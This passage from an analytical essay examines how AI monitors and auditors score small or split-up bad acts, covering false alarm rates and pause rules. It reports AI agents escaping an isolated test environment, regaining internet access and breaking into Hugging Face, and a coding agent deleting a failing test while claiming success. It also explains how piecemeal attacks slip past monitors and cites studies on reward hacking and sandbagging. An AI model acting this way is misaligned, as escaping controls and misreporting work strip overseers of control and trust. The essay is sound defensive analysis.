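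It worked less well on the split payment, where the second model sometimes gave low scores because nothing in the neutral list signalled an attack. A difference in the prompts may explain this. In the other three tests, the first model also reports whether the agent passed or failed a specific check, and the second model is told to score a failure 4 or 5. The split-payment ledger includes no such result. A model that is shown three payments of $3,100, but not told that the agent was forbidden to make a $9,500 transfer, has little reason to give a high score. This is the closest the paper comes to showing a monitor discount a small act, and the cause seems to be missing context rather than an assumption about how much thieves take.

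The comparison probably makes the ledger look better than it is. The ledger's first model received instructions tailored to each type of attack, such as looking for repeated payments, while the general monitor had to look for anything suspicious. The general monitor's instructions also stated that acting without explicit authorization was not suspicious in itself, which may have made it less likely to flag forbidden payments. All seven models tested were Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, which newer ones have since replaced.

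The effect of length is also less certain in the split-payment test than in the other three. Padding made up only about 6% of its longest records, compared with over half in the others, so its long and short records may have differed in other ways.

The bigger problem for the firm is that the researchers never tested a single $9,500 transfer, so it is unclear whether splitting it made it harder to catch. The innocent records also lacked the three transfers, so a monitor that flagged all repeated payments would do well on this test, but it would also flag every supplier the firm pays in instalments.

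A payments firm can use the idea without the first model, because ordinary software can list and total every payment to an account. This also avoids the risk that a language model leaves some out. The two-stage method is more useful where the relevant acts are scattered through emails and files.

### More reading, more rejections

An obvious remedy for piecemeal attacks is to show the monitor more actions at once. Han, Yan and Zhang tested this in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), using monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions. They made bad copies of correct plans, each differing in a single action, such as cancelling another customer's order. Six models then reviewed both versions, seeing one, two, three, five or eight actions at a time. The table gives some results for two of the models on customer service tasks for a simulated shop.

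| Actions per review | Llama 3.3 70B: bad plans caught | Llama 3.3 70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans caught | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

All six models were best at telling good plans from bad ones when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. Claude Opus 4.8's rejection of a single action has a likelihood ratio of about 30. At eight actions it rejected every plan, good or bad, so its rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence that a plan is bad. Longer reviews would seem better if only the results for bad plans were considered.

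The shop had only 31 correct plans, so its false rejection rates are imprecise. The effect was similar but smaller in a second set of tasks, in which agents operated several apps and 200 plans were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 31% of those 200 plans when it reviewed one action and 69.5% when it reviewed eight.

The false rejections came mainly from missing information. None of the actions under review had happened yet, so a monitor that reviewed eight at once could not see the results of the first seven. When Han and colleagues supplied those results in the shop test, Llama's false rejection rate for eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29%. Adding meaningless text instead made no real difference. The monitors in the bank-transfer experiment already had the results of each action, so their trouble with long records probably has a different cause.

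Pooling the reviews did not help either. Rejecting a plan if any of its five reviews rejected it blocked every correct plan in the shop test, with all six models. Combining weak alerts works only if each one is at least somewhat more common for attacks than for innocent acts, and the long reviews barely met that condition.

Asking a monitor to explain itself can also make it stricter. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14% when also asked for an explanation, and 16% under the fullest prompt. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs under both the shortest and the fullest prompt, so the extra strictness caught almost no additional faulty programs.

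But some of the apparent false alarms in such experiments are correct. The researchers had audited the benchmark's labels. The false rejection rates were far higher, at 41.9% and 60.7%, under the scoring used in the study they were replicating. Even after the audit, many of the rejections counted as false were of defective programs. An operator who thinks a monitor is too suspicious should therefore check whether the records labelled innocent really are.

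### Catching misconduct at a fixed false alarm rate

Hall and Thompson compared AI auditors on records of AI agents that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had collected and partly labelled by hand. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5% of innocent records, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and about 80% of cases of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). Researchers had created most of the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task, then editing the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

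A defender also needs to know how common misconduct is to judge what a 5% false alarm rate means. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. Suppose 2% of 100,000 sessions contain misconduct and an auditor catches all of it. The auditor then raises 2,000 true alerts and 4,900 false ones, so 29% of its alerts are real.

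Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where a defender needs to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate takes one line of arithmetic. If *r* is the share of sessions flagged, *f* the false alarm rate and *c* the share of bad sessions caught, then

share of bad sessions = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.9% of sessions. Subtracting the 5% false alarm rate, *f*, leaves 1.9%, and dividing by 0.95 gives the true figure, 2%. But the result is sensitive to errors in *f*. An operator who believed the false alarm rate was 4% would estimate that 3% of sessions were bad. When misconduct is much rarer than in this example, even a tiny error in *f* can be larger than the rate being measured, so AI auditors are much better at measuring common misbehavior than rare attacks.

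In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. A reviewer who expected dramatic sabotage could easily dismiss one missing test. But coding agents evidently do misbehave in such small ways, whether or not they are following a plan, so an attack profile for them should include these acts.

How suspicious an auditor becomes depends partly on its training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. When they rewarded findings that looked concerning, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations. To keep false alarms low, they also had to include models with nothing to find, which made up half of the training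 in their best setup. A monitor rewarded mainly for avoiding false alarms might instead learn to dismiss every minor act, because that would be an easy way to score well.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI later published a technical report that lists several earlier signals.

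| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
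| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed the failure of a shared internal service | Responders found a serious compromise and rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to Hugging Face the next |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, after three of the four signals.

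OpenAI's report doesn't say that anyone dismissed an alert because the signal looked too small. Responders investigated the June 27 alert and correctly identified where the activity came from. The report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. Perhaps scanning seemed normal for a test of hacking ability, but knowing that a test caused the activity did not settle whether the test allowed it. Fedora's developers made a similar mistake with the XZ fault.

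OpenAI also failed to connect the signals. The team in late May had seen agents using the message board, and the responders on June 27 found it too, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know that it existed or why it mattered. A shared record of alerts, searchable by service, might have connected the three signals, which is a reason to keep weak alerts even after someone has explained them.

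However, escalating an alert was not enough by itself. On July 5, responders shut down the compromised service and fixed the flaws they had found, but by July 8 agents had regained internet access and started another message board. Stopping one test run on June 27 might therefore not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI would also have had to recognize that its agents were repeatedly looking for ways around their restrictions.

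Many of the warnings that might have helped were never raised. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and 13. The activity was not small, but nobody was reading the agents' reasoning as it happened.

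OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some of the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day uses "should". Neither says how many similar alerts in those weeks were false alarms. Without that number, nobody can work out how many harmless test runs OpenAI would have had to stop to stop this one.

### Pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. The paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

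On June 27, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to stop, but the rule might not have stopped that test. The alert came from a network security tool, while the rule covers alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, though OpenAI is developing similar triggers for security signals. Someone would also have had to rate the alert as severe. And the responders could have called it a false alarm because they knew which test had caused it. The rule works only if a "false" alarm means that the activity did not happen or that the test permitted it.

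The case for the rule is stronger for July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A pause at 12:33 might have prevented that if staff had known by then which tests to pause, but they didn't link the alert to ExploitGym until later.

The expected-loss rule for reviews also works for pauses. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a real incident would cost $10 million. The pause is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1-in-500 chance of being real, so a defender could accept hundreds of unnecessary pauses for each useful one.

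The total cost depends on the monitor's false alarm rate. Suppose a company has 10,000 test runs a week and its monitor wrongly reports 1 in 1,000 as severe, so responders receive 10 false alerts a week. If they clear seven within half an hour and pause the other three runs, the pauses cost $60,000 a week, or about $3 million a year. The rule then pays for itself if it prevents one $10 million incident every three years. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, responders would receive 100 false alerts a week and would probably clear a smaller share of them in time, so the cost would be at least ten times as high.

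OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't report how often these monitors raise false alarms. It also made them better at recognizing this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so their success on the same records is only weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

Missing an incident can also be very disruptive. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Briefly pausing one test would almost certainly have disrupted its work less.

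A pause is also easier to justify than a penalty such as the IRS's seizures, because the operator can lift it if investigators find nothing wrong.

The rule does little for weak alerts because it applies only to those already rated severe. The $40 payment would not qualify, and if the firm paused its agent for each of the 80 alerts a day that it can't review, the agent would hardly ever run. A monitor can still discount an alert for looking small when it rates the alert's severity, so a company that adopts the rule should audit a random sample of the alerts that its monitors rate as minor.

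### People who rely on an AI's verdict

Thirty minutes is too short for a person to read what an agent has done. A record of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so responders will usually have to rely on an AI's summary or verdict.

METR faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. They warned that these agents were often unreliable and may have made mistakes that nobody caught. They also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

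An AI reviewer's tendency to accept an agent's explanation could be especially damaging when an alert is weak. If the agent describes an odd $40 payment as a routine test of a new account, a reviewer that believes it will probably report the payment as safe. A person who reads that report has less reason to check where the money went.

Relying on such verdicts can do serious harm even when the average effect looks modest. Suppose an AI reviewer labels 90% of real attacks suspicious and 10% safe. People catch 80% of the attacks labelled suspicious. They would catch 60% of the others if those had no label, but they catch only 20% when those are labelled safe. Overall, the "safe" labels reduce the share of attacks caught from 78% to 74%. But an attacker who learns which acts the AI reviewer labels safe can commit only those, and people then catch 20% instead of 60%. If the AI reviewer labels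 small acts safe, the people who were supposed to correct that error become more likely to dismiss those acts too.

A firm can reduce this risk by having reviewers judge a random sample of alerts before they see the AI's verdict. It can also show them the relevant evidence, such as the payee's history and the missing invoice, instead of a label. The firm could test how much reviewers rely on the label by planting a few known thefts, marking some of them "safe", and comparing how often reviewers catch the marked and unmarked ones.

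Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. Until there is a good answer, a firm has reason to use an AI reviewer from a different developer for at least some audits.

### An experiment that would isolate size

None of these experiments varied the size of a bad act while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this with records that are identical except that the agent sends $40, $400, $4,000 or $40,000 to an outside account. Each record would need a harmless counterpart in which the agent pays the same amount to a new supplier that had sent a real invoice.

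The researcher should first set one threshold that flags 1% of the innocent records across all sizes, then compare how many thefts of each size the monitor catches. If it catches fewer small thefts, it is giving them lower scores. The researcher should then repeat the comparison with a separate threshold for each size, each flagging 1% of the innocent records of that size. If the difference disappears, the monitor can recognize small thefts as well as large ones, and the operator can fix the problem by using separate thresholds. If the difference remains, the monitor is worse at telling small thefts from honest payments.

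A second version should keep the total stolen fixed. An agent could steal $9,000 in one payment, three payments of $3,000 or 30 payments of $300, and the innocent records should contain the same numbers of honest payments. That would show whether splitting a theft hides it, which the test with three $3,100 transfers could not.

The monitor should also estimate the probability of theft separately from the likely harm. The researcher should follow each alert through any later filters to a human reviewer.

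Such a test would need more records than most of these experiments used. About 80 thefts of each size would usually be enough to detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. Measuring a 1% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 innocent records.

A monitor that gives small thefts lower scores may be right to do so. Based on the firm's original records, the odds of theft should be about 33 times lower for a flagged payment under $50 than for a larger one, so a monitor that lowered the odds by a factor of 1,000 would be discounting small payments far too much. If thieves have adapted so that 90% of thefts are under $50, the odds should instead be about 13 times higher for the small payment, and any discount would be a mistake.
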